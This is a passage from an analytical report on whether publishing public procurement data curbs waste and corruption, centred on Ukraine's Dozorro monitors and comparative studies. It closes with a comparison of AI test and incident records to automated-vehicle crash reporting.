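3. The monitor phones or writes to the buyer and asks for a correction.
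4. If that fails, the monitor appeals to auditors, police or prosecutors, and uploads every letter and reply.

By 2019 Dozorro's software used 40 risk indicators, including some that measured how well buyers answered complaints. A losing bidder could complain on the platform and rate the buyer's reply from 1 to 5. According to the OECD's *DOZORRO*, a project entry from April 2019, the platform marked a tender as risky if the buyer did not reply or the reply scored below 3. This let Dozorro use losing bidders' knowledge of their trade.

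The uploaded letters show which authorities ignore complaints. They also let donors check whether the monitors are active. Each group has a public profile listing its wins and losses, and earns "Dozorro coins" that it can exchange for T-shirts, magazine subscriptions and conference places.

Monitors cannot order a buyer to do anything, so they depend heavily on the State Audit Service, the government body that checks public purchases. Kuts (2023), in *How to Improve Procurement Monitoring*, explains that an appeal from a civic group can prompt an official review of a tender, which takes up to 15 working days and appears in Prozorro. An official who corrects the violation avoids a penalty. Otherwise, the fine for a lesser offence, such as publishing information late, is UAH 1,700 (about $45 at the time). The fine for buying without a required tender can reach UAH 51,000 (about $1,400). These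 fines are small compared with the value of a construction contract, so officials probably care more about avoiding a scandal or a criminal case.

Dozorro also helped change how the State Audit Service works. The service, which had about 200 staff, used to review fewer than 3,000 tenders a year. It then began to choose tenders by risk and record each step online, as Dozorro did, and in 2019 it reviewed almost 9,000. Dozorro's organisers credit their own pressure for the change, though the economy ministry and the auditors also took part. If the organisers are right, that pressure may have mattered more than many of the individual complaints, because the auditors have legal powers that the monitors lack.

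### Violations, appeals and "wins"

Dozorro's results have appeared in several forms over the years, and each count measures something different.

| Date of count | What it covers | Successes | Official responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within two years of the 2016 launch | 14,000 feedback reports | About 50% "resolved" | 22 criminal charges, 79 sanctions |
| April 2019 | Cases reviewed by Dozorro's experts | One third "resolved" | Not given |
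| About September 2020 | 30,014 tenders with violations | 4,215 fixed (14%) | Audits, investigations or other action begun in 19,574 tenders |
| Undated, 2020 or later | Over 35,000 appeals to authorities | 3,700 "wins" (about 11%) | 48 criminal proceedings (about 0.14%) |

The earliest figures come from the Open Government Partnership's *Empowering citizen watchdogs*, and the last row comes from *Public Procurement Monitoring Ecosystem*, a set of slides by Kozlovtseva, who worked for Transparency International Ukraine. The counts don't show that the success rate fell because authorities lost interest. A feedback report might be one bidder's complaint about an unclear document, which a buyer can resolve in an afternoon, and a single tender can lead to several appeals.

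The 2020 count is the most useful because it follows tenders through more than one step. Out of every 100 tenders in which monitors registered a violation, they prompted some official action in 65 and helped to fix 14. The organisers said they did not know whether the official actions would produce real results. Some buyers presumably corrected a tender after a phone call, without any official action, so official action may have led to a correction in fewer than 14 of those 65 tenders.

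These figures start with violations that monitors had already found and leave out the tenders they opened and found to be in order. The OECD entry put the number of tenders at 4,500 a day, which would mean more than 3 million over three years even if buyers announced them only on working days. On that rough basis, monitors registered violations in fewer than 1 per cent of tenders and helped to fix about one in 800. Most tenders are probably too small to deserve much attention, but a public buyer could still expect to announce hundreds before outsiders helped to correct one.

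The appeals figures look worse, with roughly one criminal proceeding for every 730 appeals, or 0.14 per cent. However, many violations, such as a missing document, are not crimes, so this rate does not measure how often the police ignored evidence of theft.

All these figures come from Transparency International Ukraine or from organisations that support this kind of work, and the monitors themselves usually decide what counts as a "violation". The figures also conflict. According to the Open Contracting Partnership's *Ukraine*, Dozorro had helped to fix 8,646 tenders by mid-2020, more than double the total in the other account from a few months later. The two accounts may define a fix differently. The 14 per cent figure is best treated as a rough guide.

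### What happened to the criminal cases

Ukrainian investigators open criminal proceedings by entering a report in a register, which starts the pre-trial investigation. They may later decide that nobody committed a crime.

After appeals from Dozorro, investigators opened 41 proceedings in 2023, about 5 per cent of the 779 procurement cases registered that year. All but one concerned overpricing. When Transparency International Ukraine followed up all 41 in spring 2024, two had led to indictments in court, investigators had closed five because they found no crime, and 34 were still under investigation. The lack of convictions is not surprising, because the oldest case had begun less than a year and a half earlier.

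It is hard to say whether Dozorro's cases do better or worse than others, because Ukraine has no statistics on how many procurement cases end in conviction. It records verdicts by article of the criminal code, not by field. About 180 procurement cases a year now go to court, up from about 100.

The number of new cases has since fallen. Andrii Borovyk, who directs Transparency International Ukraine, told Media Center Ukraine (2025) that the group's reports had led to about 40 criminal investigations in 2024. For 2025, the group's *Annual report 2025* (2026) gives 14, while its year-end review, *A year of resilience and change*, gives 13. The police may have become less responsive, or more buyers may have corrected their prices before the monitors needed to involve the police.

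### Savings in wartime

Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022 interrupted public scrutiny. The government relaxed its purchasing rules, and from March to August Prozorro had less than a quarter as many competitive lots as a year earlier, according to Kuts, Rusina and Shvadchak (2024), in *Public Procurement 2023*. In October 2022 the government brought back open bidding in a simpler form. Buyers may withhold exact addresses for security reasons. Since 2023 defence buyers have had to report the prices of many goods, though not of weapons or ammunition. They can wait until after martial law ends to publish the contracts.

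This kind of secrecy has not completely stopped the monitors. When a National Guard institute in Kyiv commissioned a building at an undisclosed site, analysts could still read the contractor's price list and object to the price of concrete.

Dozorro's own analysts now concentrate on construction, where a contractor's cost estimate may list materials far above their usual price. The analysts compare these estimates with shop and supplier prices, then ask the buyer to revise the estimate. In one estimate for a school shelter in Kyiv, cable clips were priced at 500 times the market rate. The buyer ignored the monitors' letters and refused to hand over documents, so the monitors complained to the national ombudsman, who issued an administrative report. The buyer eventually cut the contract by UAH 16 million.

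The type of contract affects how easily a buyer can respond. If the price is adjustable, the buyer and builder can correct the cost of materials as they sign off each stage of the work, but changing a fixed price requires a supplementary agreement, which the builder can refuse. Once the buyer has paid, the monitors usually turn to the police.

Dozorro's specialists reviewed 775 purchases in 2025 and reported savings of UAH 1.1 billion, about $26 million. That was down from about UAH 2 billion in 2024, but Transparency International Ukraine's *DOZORRO turns 9* notes that the group had made its counting method stricter. In the first seven months of 2026 the specialists sent 365 requests and reported UAH 568 million in savings, according to Transparency International Ukraine (2026).

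These totals combine several kinds of result, and the mixture varies a great deal from month to month:

| Result counted, in UAH million | August 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer and contractor reduced the price | 16.7 | 152.3 | 161.1 |
| They ended the contract | – | 8.0 | 16.2 |
| Buyer cancelled the purchase and did not announce it again | – | 66.5 | 2.1 |
| Suspected overpayment became part of a criminal case | 27.8 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
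| Total | About 45 | 239.7 | 184.2 |

The last kind of result, money named in a criminal case, is hardly a saving. Transparency International Ukraine's *Criminal proceedings and contract adjustments* shows that such money made up more than 60 per cent of the August 2025 total. The city of Kramatorsk, for example, had already paid for repairs to a school building when prosecutors opened an investigation, yet Transparency International Ukraine counted the suspected overpayment of UAH 2 million as saved. The city had not recovered the money, though it may yet do so. An investigation can still influence a contract that is under way. At a medical centre in Kyiv, the buyer reduced the price in the same month that prosecutors opened a case.

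The benefit of cancelling a contract is also hard to measure. A school in Pavlohrad planned a radiation shelter for UAH 128 million, and Dozorro calculated that materials were overpriced by UAH 6.5 million. The school replied that the comparison was inappropriate, then ended the contract by mutual consent within days. Transparency International Ukraine's *UAH 239.7 million in savings* counts the UAH 6.5 million as a success. But no work on the shelter had begun, and in wartime a delay may do more harm to pupils than overpaying for concrete would have done to the city. The school benefits only if it gets a similar shelter for less money without a long wait.

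Price reductions are the most convincing results, especially when the buyer lowers the prices that the monitors questioned. In January 2026 Dozorro's analysts objected to UAH 144 million in a UAH 3 billion contract for a cancer centre in Kharkiv. The buyer replied that the analysts had ignored the danger of working near the front line, but in June the contract price fell to UAH 2.52 billion. The analysts compared the old and new estimates and found lower prices on the items they had listed. The price of steel pipes, for example, had fallen from UAH 1,435 to UAH 254 a metre. The analysts took credit only for the UAH 144 million they had identified, not the full reduction of UAH 480 million.

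That contract accounted for a quarter of the savings reported for the first seven months of 2026. The buyer later signed another contract with the same builder for additional work, and the analysts suspect that it also includes an overpayment, of UAH 26.2 million.

Some earlier claims were less clearly tied to the monitors' work. In May 2025 Dozorro identified UAH 5 million in possible overpayments on a different shelter in Kharkiv. State auditors also examined the tender, found that the materials in the contract did not match the specification, and ordered the buyer to end the contract. Transparency International Ukraine's *May results* counts more than UAH 18 million from this case, although the auditors' order seems to have been decisive.

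Transparency International Ukraine's *In six months DOZORRO helped the state save over UAH 383 million* (2026) describes two buyers that cut contract prices after analysts wrote to them. After a letter about a kindergarten near Kharkiv, the buyer cut the contract by UAH 2.9 million but left unchanged the panels that cost over three times the market price. The water company in Pavlohrad never answered a letter about a sewage collector, but weeks later it cut the price by UAH 3.2 million, partly by lowering the cost of pipes the analysts had mentioned. The timing makes the letter a likely cause of the second cut, but a firmer test would look at how often buyers cut prices in similar contracts when nobody writes to them.

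Some buyers also have reasonable objections. Shop prices may leave out delivery, and buyers cite expert reviews that approved the overall costs, although Dozorro replies that such reviews do not check the price of each material. Ukrainian rules restrict the wages and profit that builders can include in an estimate, so some builders inflate the price of materials to make up the difference. Part of what looks like theft may therefore be ordinary wages and profit recorded as material costs. Kramatorsk responded to Dozorro's first letter by cutting labour costs and leaving the price of materials unchanged.

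Still, the monitors cost little compared with what they may save. Transparency International Ukraine spent UAH 87.5 million on all its work in 2025, including its work on courts and city governments. If just a tenth of the reported UAH 1.1 billion in savings was real and due to Dozorro, it would exceed the group's entire spending. Ukrainian taxpayers paid almost nothing for this work, because grants supplied 96 per cent of the group's income. The largest donors were Sweden's aid agency and the European Commission. Few volunteers would take on work such as checking the price of drywall in 775 construction projects. Transparency International Ukraine advises would-be monitors to specialise because, it says, oversight works only when it is professional.

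### Auditors who start too late

The public can see a tender before the buyer signs the contract, but the authorities often act afterwards. In 2024 state auditors began more than 81.8 per cent of their reviews after the buyer had signed and published the contract, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Public procurement without the hype*. By then most violations can no longer be corrected. For instance, if a buyer unfairly excludes the cheapest bidder, an auditor can stop the award during the tender. After the contract is signed, the options are to keep it or to end it when the work may be half done.

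Dozorro's researchers pointed this out to the State Audit Service and recommended earlier reviews. The share of preventive reviews rose from 30 per cent in February 2025 to 40 per cent in September, and exceeded 50 per cent in some months. The researchers could examine the service's work because its reviews are also published in Prozorro, with dates.

Dozorro is often late too. Its analysts wrote to the Kharkiv cancer centre's buyer about three months after the contract was signed. Their largest saving of 2025, more than UAH 95 million, came from 13 insulation projects in Dnipro. They first studied these projects in spring 2024 and confirmed the result a year later. These contracts could still be corrected because construction takes a long time, but a buyer of medicines or fuel may have received and used everything before the first letter arrives.

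### Paraguay and Colombia

Published data can also speed up existing monitoring. reAcción, a civic group in the Paraguayan city of Ciudad del Este, checks how officials spend public money meant for schools. Gathering the documents used to take six to eight months, but took about three weeks with online contract data. Paraguay opened an improved procurement portal in April 2015, and people interviewed by Adam and colleagues thought it had made the data somewhat easier for the public to understand and reuse. The time saved is only in gathering documents, and someone still has to visit a school to check whether a new classroom was built.

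In 2016 Paraguay's education minister resigned after allegations that the ministry had overpaid for supplies. Contract records gave people prices they could check and quote. But the resignation came during large protests by secondary school students, who occupied their schools and also complained about unsafe buildings and poor teaching conditions. The records probably made the allegations harder to deny, but it is doubtful that they would have led to the resignation without pressure from the protests.

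In Colombia, officials did much of the work that civic groups do in Ukraine. Purchasing data helped expose price-fixing in the supply of school meals in Bogotá. The city's education department and the national procurement agency redesigned the contracts to buy food separately from packing and delivery. Officials could then compare suppliers' prices for each item, and fruit stood out as a problem. The competition authority could investigate the suppliers itself, whereas a newspaper or volunteer group would have had to request an investigation.

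The Bogotá case is good evidence for collecting detailed, comparable data, but weaker evidence for publishing it, because officials could have analysed the same prices in a private database. Publication may have helped by showing new suppliers that they could compete and by making it harder for established ones to dispute the figures. But neither effect is easy to separate from that of redesigning the contracts.

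### What software added

Software has been most useful for deciding which records to open. Dozorro's developers showed experienced monitors pairs of tenders and asked them to choose the one that deserved more attention. From these choices, a machine-learning model learned which combinations of risk indicators the experts took most seriously. The developers later began to adjust the model using violations that monitors had registered. They reported a significant improvement in finding risky tenders, especially those involving collusion between bidders, but gave no error rates.

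Recent monthly reports suggest that Dozorro's analysts are good at choosing which purchases to review. They found possible violations in 54 of the 61 purchases they reviewed in November 2025, 46 of 84 in December and 72 of 127 in July 2026. A random sample of tenders would presumably contain far fewer. It's unclear how much software helps them choose, because they also know which kinds of building project tend to have inflated estimates. They may also label doubtful cases as violations more readily than an auditor would.

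A model trained on past discoveries may also miss types of fraud that nobody has yet caught. If monitors have mostly found overpriced concrete, it will keep flagging tenders with a similar profile. Checking some tenders at random would help reveal what the indicators miss, but analysts would spend time on many harmless ones.

Authorities don't always use the indicators available to them. Automated indicators prompted 1.25 per cent of auditors' reviews in October 2024 and 61 per cent in December, but only 21 per cent by the following April. Dozorro's public analysis tool now shows outsiders which indicators prompted an official review.

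Brazil's Serenata de Amor project automated more of the complaint process. In 2016, programmers raised money from the public to check the expenses of members of the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, who can claim back meals, travel and other work expenses. Their program, Rosie, compared each claim with the rules and with other claims, and could detect an unusually expensive lunch or meals in distant cities on the same day. It then posted suspicious claims on Twitter with a request for the deputy and the public to explain them.

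In early 2017 volunteers checked part of Rosie's output by hand and reported about 630 claims to the Chamber. They involved more than 200 deputies and totalled about R$379,000, or roughly R$600 per claim. Some deputies repaid money, generally in small amounts. A flagged claim did not prove wrongdoing, since a large bill might cover a legitimate expense or contain a typing error. Rosie could check years of claims in one run, but the Chamber's staff still had to examine receipts one at a time, and deputies were not required to answer tweets about their claims.

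## Measured effects of publishing procurement data

Dozorro's savings totals and Rosie's counts of suspicious expense claims include only faults that somebody caught, so they exclude any deterrent effect. Other researchers have measured what happened to purchasing as a whole, and their results appear encouraging. McDevitt rated 67 per cent of the studies in the 2022 Open Government Partnership review as largely positive about open contracting, 25 per cent as mixed and 8 per cent as largely negative.

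These percentages are a poor guide to the effect of publication, since many of the studies also measure electronic procurement. South Korea's electronic system, for example, cut the time officials needed to process a contract from over 30 hours to two, but a system closed to the public could also have done this. Some of the rated studies do not measure an effect of publication at all. The largely positive group includes a finding that few Australian federal contracts have confidentiality clauses, and the largely negative group includes a study of price preferences for small firms in Californian road auctions.

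In Ukraine's Prozorro system, the effect of publishing procurement data is hard to separate from the effects of other changes. The Centre for Global Development's *Examining the impact of e-procurement in Ukraine* (2019) compared contracts that buyers opened to competition before and after the reform. It found some evidence of more bidders, lower costs and faster purchases. McDevitt reports that final prices were 3.5 to 5.8 per cent lower relative to the buyers' estimates. But Prozorro also made electronic auctions the default, and the reform banned awards above the estimated price. That ban alone would lower final prices relative to estimates, even if no outsider read the tenders.

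A few studies better isolate the effect of publishing information. When Oklahoma began publishing its own cost estimates before companies bid for highway work, average and winning bids fell, especially on complex projects. In Italy, tenders advertised on the national procurement website drew more bidders, more winners from outside the area and larger discounts than tenders advertised in local newspapers. Both effects came through companies that wanted the work, so neither result shows that citizens or watchdogs can improve purchasing by checking contracts.

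### Before and after in Mexico, Paraguay and Slovakia

Adam and colleagues chose three reforms that mainly changed what the public could see or how easily they could see it: Slovakia's 2011 publication law, Paraguay's 2015 portal, and Mexico's release of federal contract data in an international standard format in November 2017. None of the governments did much to publicise the data or train people to use them, so the estimates are close to the effect of the data alone.

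Simply comparing two years could mislead, because if a government builds motorways one year and repairs potholes the next, the number of bidders will change whatever it publishes. The researchers therefore grouped contracts by product type, size, buyer, tender procedure and month, and dropped any group that had contracts only from before the reform or only from after it. In Paraguay this removed 36 per cent of the 15,169 contracts from the year after the launch. The researchers then estimated the average change in each outcome, using a year on either side of the reform in Slovakia and Paraguay but only three months on either side in Mexico.

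The analysis of Slovakia uses two samples. The broad one leaves out only unusual contracts. The narrow one also leaves out tenders below €30,000 and buyers that appear only after the reform, because a new procurement law in April 2011 had brought smaller purchases and more public bodies under the rules.

| Change in Slovakia, 2010 to 2011 | Broad sample | Narrow sample |
|---|---|---|
| Share of single-bidder tenders | No significant change | Down 19 percentage points |
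| Average number of bids | Up by one | Up by two |
| Share of restricted or negotiated tenders | Down 16 percentage points | No significant change |
| Final price relative to estimate | Down 1.9 percentage points (weak evidence) | No significant change |

An increase in the number of bids is the only result common to both samples. Supporters of the reform can cite the narrow sample's 19-point fall in single-bidder tenders, which McDevitt's summary gives without the broad sample's result. The narrow sample compares more similar purchases, but it is very small.

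Neither sample can separate the effect of publication from the effects of the other changes that year. The April 2011 law made electronic auctions compulsory for the largest contracts and required buyers to justify every condition they set for bidders. It also raised the minimum number of companies that buyers had to invite to a restricted tender from five to ten. Any of these rules could have attracted more bids. Hundreds of officials had also lost their posts because of the change of government in July 2010. Matching similar contracts from 2010 and 2011 does not remove the effects of these differences between the two years.

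In Mexico, the share of single-bidder contracts rose by 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on whether the sample included direct awards, which buyers make without an open call. The average number of bids also rose. But only about a fifth of the records included the number of bids, and neither change was statistically significant when the researchers used only contracts with a product code. Records of the tender procedure were complete. Excluding direct awards, the share of tenders that were not fully open fell by about 2 percentage points. A presidential election was approaching, which may have affected what agencies bought and how.

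Paraguay had the best data of the three countries. The share of contracts going to repeat winners rose by 5 per cent, which the researchers considered a substantial and statistically significant worsening. Companies got about eight more days to prepare their bids, possibly because a new electronic complaints system let bidders object to short deadlines. Competition seemed to decline slightly, but buyers did not have to record losing bidders. If a reform leads officials to keep fuller records, competition can appear to grow even if it has not.

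Adam and colleagues concluded that none of the three reforms had a consistent short-term effect large enough to matter for policy. The results count against the hope that releasing more or tidier data will quickly improve purchasing by itself. They are not strong evidence against transparency in general, because all three countries already published a good deal before the reforms, and a year is a short time for journalists and companies to learn to use new data. In Mexico, most organisations that analysed contracts still preferred the older files.

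### Making public data easier to use

A comparison over a longer period did find an effect from easier access. The European Union publishes notices of large government contracts on a website called Tenders Electronic Daily. In July 2015 it began letting anyone download past notices in bulk. The notices were already public, but people could now analyse thousands of contracts at once.

Duguay, Rauter and Samuels (2023), in *The Impact of Open Data on Public Procurement*, compared contracts above the size threshold for publication on the site with contracts below it. Changes in the economy or in national politics should affect both groups, but only the larger contracts became easier to study. If L is the share of larger contracts awarded through open bidding and S the share of smaller ones, the estimated effect is

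(L after − L before) − (S after − S before)

Suppose open bidding rises from 70 to 78 per cent of larger contracts and from 70 to 73 per cent of smaller ones. The difference between the two rises, 5 points, is the estimated effect of the new files. The estimate would be wrong if something else changed for the larger contracts alone at about the same time.

Duguay and colleagues found that officials became more likely to award the larger contracts through open bidding. The pattern of the increase was consistent with NGOs and investigative journalists scrutinising officials more closely, and with national regulators learning from the data. However, these contracts also became more likely to need costly modifications later.

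In *Interesting paper on effects of open procurement data on outcomes*, Sanchez-Graells summarised several effect sizes from a 2019 working paper. Contract values fell by about 8 per cent, and officials became 8.7 percentage points more likely to choose a new supplier. The chance of a later modification rose by 2.9 percentage points. The published article reaches the same conclusions about open bidding and modifications.

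The extra modifications came mainly from contracts with new suppliers, and performance declined more on complex projects. Open bidding makes it harder for an official to turn down a cheap bidder with a poor reputation. In the 2019 figures, officials also became 38 per cent more likely to choose on price alone. A town that hires the same builder every year may be corrupt, or may have found a good builder. Similarly, a European study cited by Flynn (2025) in *Open Data in Public Procurement Research* found that buyers with less discretion paid higher prices.

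The 2019 figures allow a rough comparison of the gain and the loss. Let s be the average saving as a share of the contract price, m the increase in the chance of a modification, and k the cost of each extra modification as a share of the contract price. The saving is larger than the added cost if

s > m × k

With s at 0.08 and m at 0.029, an extra modification would have to cost about 2.8 times the original contract to cancel the saving. Few modifications can be that expensive, so the state probably saved money overall. However, the calculation excludes bad work that never leads to a formal modification, and part of the 8 per cent may come from smaller purchases instead of lower prices.

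Few ordinary citizens are likely to have used the files. *Analysing the European Union's Tenders Electronic Daily* (2018) describes their structure as extremely difficult to understand and the files as unlikely to serve accountability efficiently. If both studies are right, a few specialists produced the effect, perhaps helped by officials who expected scrutiny. Some of the measured change could also be a change in reporting, because public buyers fill in the notices themselves and, as Flynn points out, generally nobody audits such data.

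The European study by Duguay and colleagues and the study by Adam and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. Duguay and colleagues had data up to the end of 2018, more than three years after the change, and a comparison group that faced the same events, while Adam and colleagues had neither such a long follow-up nor such a comparison group. The most reliable Mexican result from Adam and colleagues, a small move towards open tenders, is also in the same direction as the European result.

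### Information before and after the award

Companies can use a published call for tenders to decide whether to bid, but information published after the buyer has chosen a winner comes too late for anyone else to compete. *Lights on the Shadows of Public Procurement* (Bauhr, Czibik and colleagues, 2020) tests whether this difference in timing affects how often tenders attract only one bidder, a common indicator of corruption risk. The study uses data on more than 3.5 million European contracts from 2006 to 2015.

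The Open Contracting Partnership's *Greater transparency in calls for tenders could save Europe billions* (2017) gives each contract one score for information published before the award and another for information published afterwards. The first score covers items such as the selection method, the expected duration and a precise description of the product. The second includes the winner's name, the final value and any subcontracting. Overall, each additional item published was associated with a fall of 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in the share of single-bidder tenders, but only items published before the award had a significant effect.

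Publishing one more item per contract has a small effect. About 23 per cent of EU contracts go to a sole bidder, according to figures cited by Titl, an economist at Utrecht University, so an extra item would bring in a second bidder for between one in 58 and one in 33 of them. The researchers estimated that publishing five more items per contract would save €3.6 billion to €6.3 billion a year across the EU. They based this on single-bidder contracts costing 7.1 per cent more on average than others. But some contracts attract one bidder because the work is unusual, and those might stay expensive even if a second company bid.

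A missing item can also result from a rigged tender rather than cause the rigging. An official who has already picked the winner has a reason to keep the call vague. If the law requires the call to state the expected duration, that official can still write conditions that only one company meets. Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret. Fazekas observed in *Is Sunlight Really the Best Disinfectant?* that the best-governed countries in Europe have the least transparent procurement. Countries with more corruption have more reason to demand openness, so this pattern is hardly evidence that secrecy keeps officials honest.

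The finding about timing is compatible with the effect of the EU's downloadable files, which contained past notices, because the two studies concern different uses of the data. A single award notice comes too late to bring another bidder to that tender. With an archive of thousands of notices, a journalist or regulator can see that a ministry keeps buying from one company, and officials who know this may run the next tender differently. In its first year, Slovakia's register was little help in attracting bidders or spotting such patterns, because it published contracts after signature and many of them were scanned pages.

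### Public reviews and collusion in Ukraine

Publishing procurement data may also help cartels. Companies in a cartel agree in advance which of them will win a tender, and the others bid high or stay out. Each member can gain by breaking the agreement and bidding low. The University of Bristol's *Transparency in public procurement is necessary, but not for all to see* argues that openness about bids helps members spot and punish anyone who does this, which keeps the cartel stable. McDevitt found no known case of a cartel using open contracting data to police its members, but a cartel that did so successfully might never be discovered.

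Research on Ukraine found the opposite effect. Titl (2020), in *Online Public Procurement System Reduces Collusion in Ukraine*, describes work with Bruno Baránek and Leon Musolff on the online system that lets the public review tenders and report abuse. They concluded that this monitoring reduced collusion, and found little evidence that companies used the reviews to sabotage rivals. McDevitt reports that they estimated a 20.6 per cent fall in prices and an overall welfare gain of 2.68 to 3.11 per cent of total procurement spending.

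The price estimate deserves some caution. It is several times the saving that the earlier study found for the whole Prozorro reform, and a gap that large is hard to explain unless the estimate applies mainly to markets where companies had been colluding. Titl's study for the Greens/EFA, *Why should we make EU public procurement more transparent*, describes the relationship as an association between monitoring, lower prices and less collusion. Titl also said in 2020 that it was too early to tell whether hospitals and roads had improved.

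Such estimates depend on correctly identifying which companies collude, because honest competitors can also bid in patterns that look suspicious. Baránek, Musolff and Titl have continued to work on that problem in *Detection of Collusive Networks in Multistage Auctions* (2026).

### Experiments with auditors and monitors

Researchers can avoid many of these difficulties by choosing at random which projects outsiders will watch. The watched and unwatched projects should then be alike on average, including in ways nobody recorded. McDevitt's review describes several experiments of this kind.

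| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, over 600 village roads (Olken) | Raised the chance of an audit from 4 to 100 per cent | Missing spending fell by 8 percentage points |
| The same Indonesian roads | Community review meetings and anonymous comment forms | Fewer missing wages, but little effect on the cost of materials |
| Peru, 200 district governments (Lagunes) | Warned some districts that a civic group, supported by the anti-corruption agency, would monitor them | Similar completion rate, 51 per cent lower cost |
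| Afghanistan, roads in five provinces (Berman and colleagues) | Involved trained community members in monitoring | Better and more durable roads |
| Costa Rica, public investment projects (Rossi and colleagues) | Published information about some projects online | After three months, physical progress 8 points higher and financial progress 18 points higher |

The Indonesian experiment tested official audits and public participation on the same kind of project. When an audit was certain, less of the money recorded as spent was missing from the finished work. Public participation had an effect mainly on wages. Labourers notice at once if they are underpaid, but a road with too little gravel harms each villager only slightly and takes some expertise to detect. Olken concluded that public monitoring may work better for things people receive individually, such as schooling or medical care, and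 that professional auditors may be more effective for roads.

Audits did not remove the incentive to cheat. When an audit was certain, more of the project jobs went to family members. This suggests that some officials switched from taking money to giving favours, which an auditor checking materials and invoices would be less likely to catch.

The Afghan result is more favourable to public monitoring, and training probably explains much of the difference. The monitors learned how to assess a road and report what they found, and their communities were organised enough to act on it. The improvements extended along the whole monitored road, beyond the villages that received training. Villagers can therefore help oversee a technical project, but inviting them to a meeting may not be enough.

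In the Peruvian experiment, a civic group backed by a public agency monitored the projects. Monitoring saved an average of about $75,000 per project, which implies that an unmonitored project cost roughly $147,000. An effect this large needs to be replicated elsewhere before other governments rely on it. The experiment measured the combined effect of the civic group and the agency. A warning from the group alone might have achieved much less, because districts would have had less to fear from ignoring it.

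The experiment in Costa Rica came closest to testing the effect of publication alone. It suggests that officials can respond to visibility even before an outsider finds a fault. The effect on the pace of projects was stronger in the short term and for smaller projects, and faster progress does not prove that the work was honest or good. If officials notice that nobody comments on the published projects, they may well return to their old pace.

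Prices in Buenos Aires followed a similar course after the city began monitoring what its hospitals paid and ran a public campaign against corruption. Prices of basic supplies fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months, and later rose again but stayed 10 per cent below their original level.

Strict scrutiny can also discourage useful spending. In Brazil, random audits of federal money for health care reduced over-invoicing and manipulated tenders, but local governments also spent less, and immunisation coverage and the supply of hospital beds worsened. Measured only by irregular tenders, the audits would have looked successful. The researchers suggested that officials spent less because they either could no longer profit from purchases or feared punishment for honest mistakes.

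Counting only recovered money can make oversight look like a much worse investment than it is. An Indonesian programme for the urban poor spent $24 million on training and oversight, 13 per cent of the project's cost, and recovered only $32,000. If the oversight discouraged theft as the road audits did, most of its benefit was money that was never stolen, which the recovered sum does not include.

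### Who has to be able to act

The evidence that publishing procurement data has an effect is strongest for bidders. A company that reads about a tender can improve the outcome by making a better offer, without anyone having to investigate or punish wrongdoing. A journalist or watchdog that finds an overpriced contract has to persuade someone else to act. This difference probably explains why information published before the award has the clearest effect.

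Complaints bodies, auditors and voters can all act on published procurement data. In a World Bank survey of 34,000 companies in 88 countries, described by the Open Contracting Partnership, kickbacks were fewer and smaller in countries that combined transparent procurement with independent complaint procedures and external audits. These countries may differ from others in many other ways, so the survey is only suggestive evidence that the combination reduces kickbacks.

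Bauhr and colleagues found a similar pattern among voters, using a survey that asked Europeans what they would do if their preferred party were involved in a major corruption case. Information published before the award was more strongly linked with competition in regions where more people said they would vote for another party, and where politicians therefore had more to lose from a suspicious tender.

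In the 2019 version of the European study, the rise in open bidding came from countries that lacked effective institutions for monitoring officials, which led Sanchez-Graells to consider whether strong institutional oversight might be an alternative to open data. Frigo and Mocetti (2025), in *The effects of digitalization on the functioning of the public sector*, studied compulsory electronic procurement in Italy and found the largest gains in local authorities that had been opaque and in those with better-qualified staff. The Italian reform also changed how officials ran tenders, so the gains cannot all be attributed to publication. Still, the two studies together suggest that openness helps most where scrutiny was weak, and that it helps more when officials are capable of improving.

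Governments cannot know which companies will bid or which reporters will notice a pattern, so it makes sense to publish to everyone. Detailed calls for tenders and downloadable archives cost little compared with the possible savings. But a government that already provides them would probably gain more by hiring auditors, or by giving a complaints body the power to stop bad tenders, than by building another portal.

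## Public records of crashes, drug trials, pollution and content moderation

The clearest gains from publishing procurement data came when companies read calls for tenders and made better offers. Companies don't bid on safety tests or accidents, so any gains from publishing AI records would have to come through other readers. The table compares the conditions that help outsiders use contract data with the conditions for two kinds of AI record.

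| Condition | Government contracts | AI test reports | AI incident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures that readers can compare | Prices, numbers of bidders | Scores on shared benchmarks, but each developer chooses its tests and settings | Counts of harm, usually without the amount of use |
| Readers with a personal stake | Losing bidders | Rival developers, large customers | Injured people, their lawyers and insurers |
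| A body that hears complaints | Often a review body or auditor | In California, only an Attorney General who may choose to sue | In California, an office that may choose whether to review reports from the public |
| Evidence outside the record | Shop prices, the finished road | Tests of the released model | Police reports, video, witnesses |

Test reports meet few of these conditions. Two developers may publish scores on the same benchmark, but if one gave its model more attempts, a reader can't compare the scores the way an auditor compares two prices for the same pipe. Incident records do better on the last row because accidents often leave traces that the company does not control. The people harmed have a reason to look for those traces if they know an AI system was involved.

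Regulators have for years published similar records about other technologies. Crash reports are the closest match to AI incident records. Drug-trial registries let readers compare what researchers planned to measure with what they reported, much as a reader might compare a developer's safety framework with its system card. Pollution inventories and databases of removed posts rely on companies to report their own conduct, as most AI disclosure does.

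### Crashes of automated vehicles

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required carmakers and robotaxi operators to report certain crashes in which an automated system was on within 30 seconds of the crash. The order covers driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD), which requires a human to watch the road, and automated driving systems such as Waymo's, which need no driver.

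NHTSA publishes the reports every month. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies can ask the agency to withhold three fields as business secrets: the software version, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. They don't have to report how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel.

New rules took effect in June 2025. Companies now have five days to report the most severe crashes and report others monthly, and usually only one company reports each crash. They must report minor crashes of automated driving systems only if property damage exceeds a threshold. These changes remove many duplicate and minor reports but make it harder to compare crash counts from before and after the change. The order was due to expire in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying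 crash reporting requirements*, and NHTSA planned to make it permanent. Companies were still filing reports in summer 2026.

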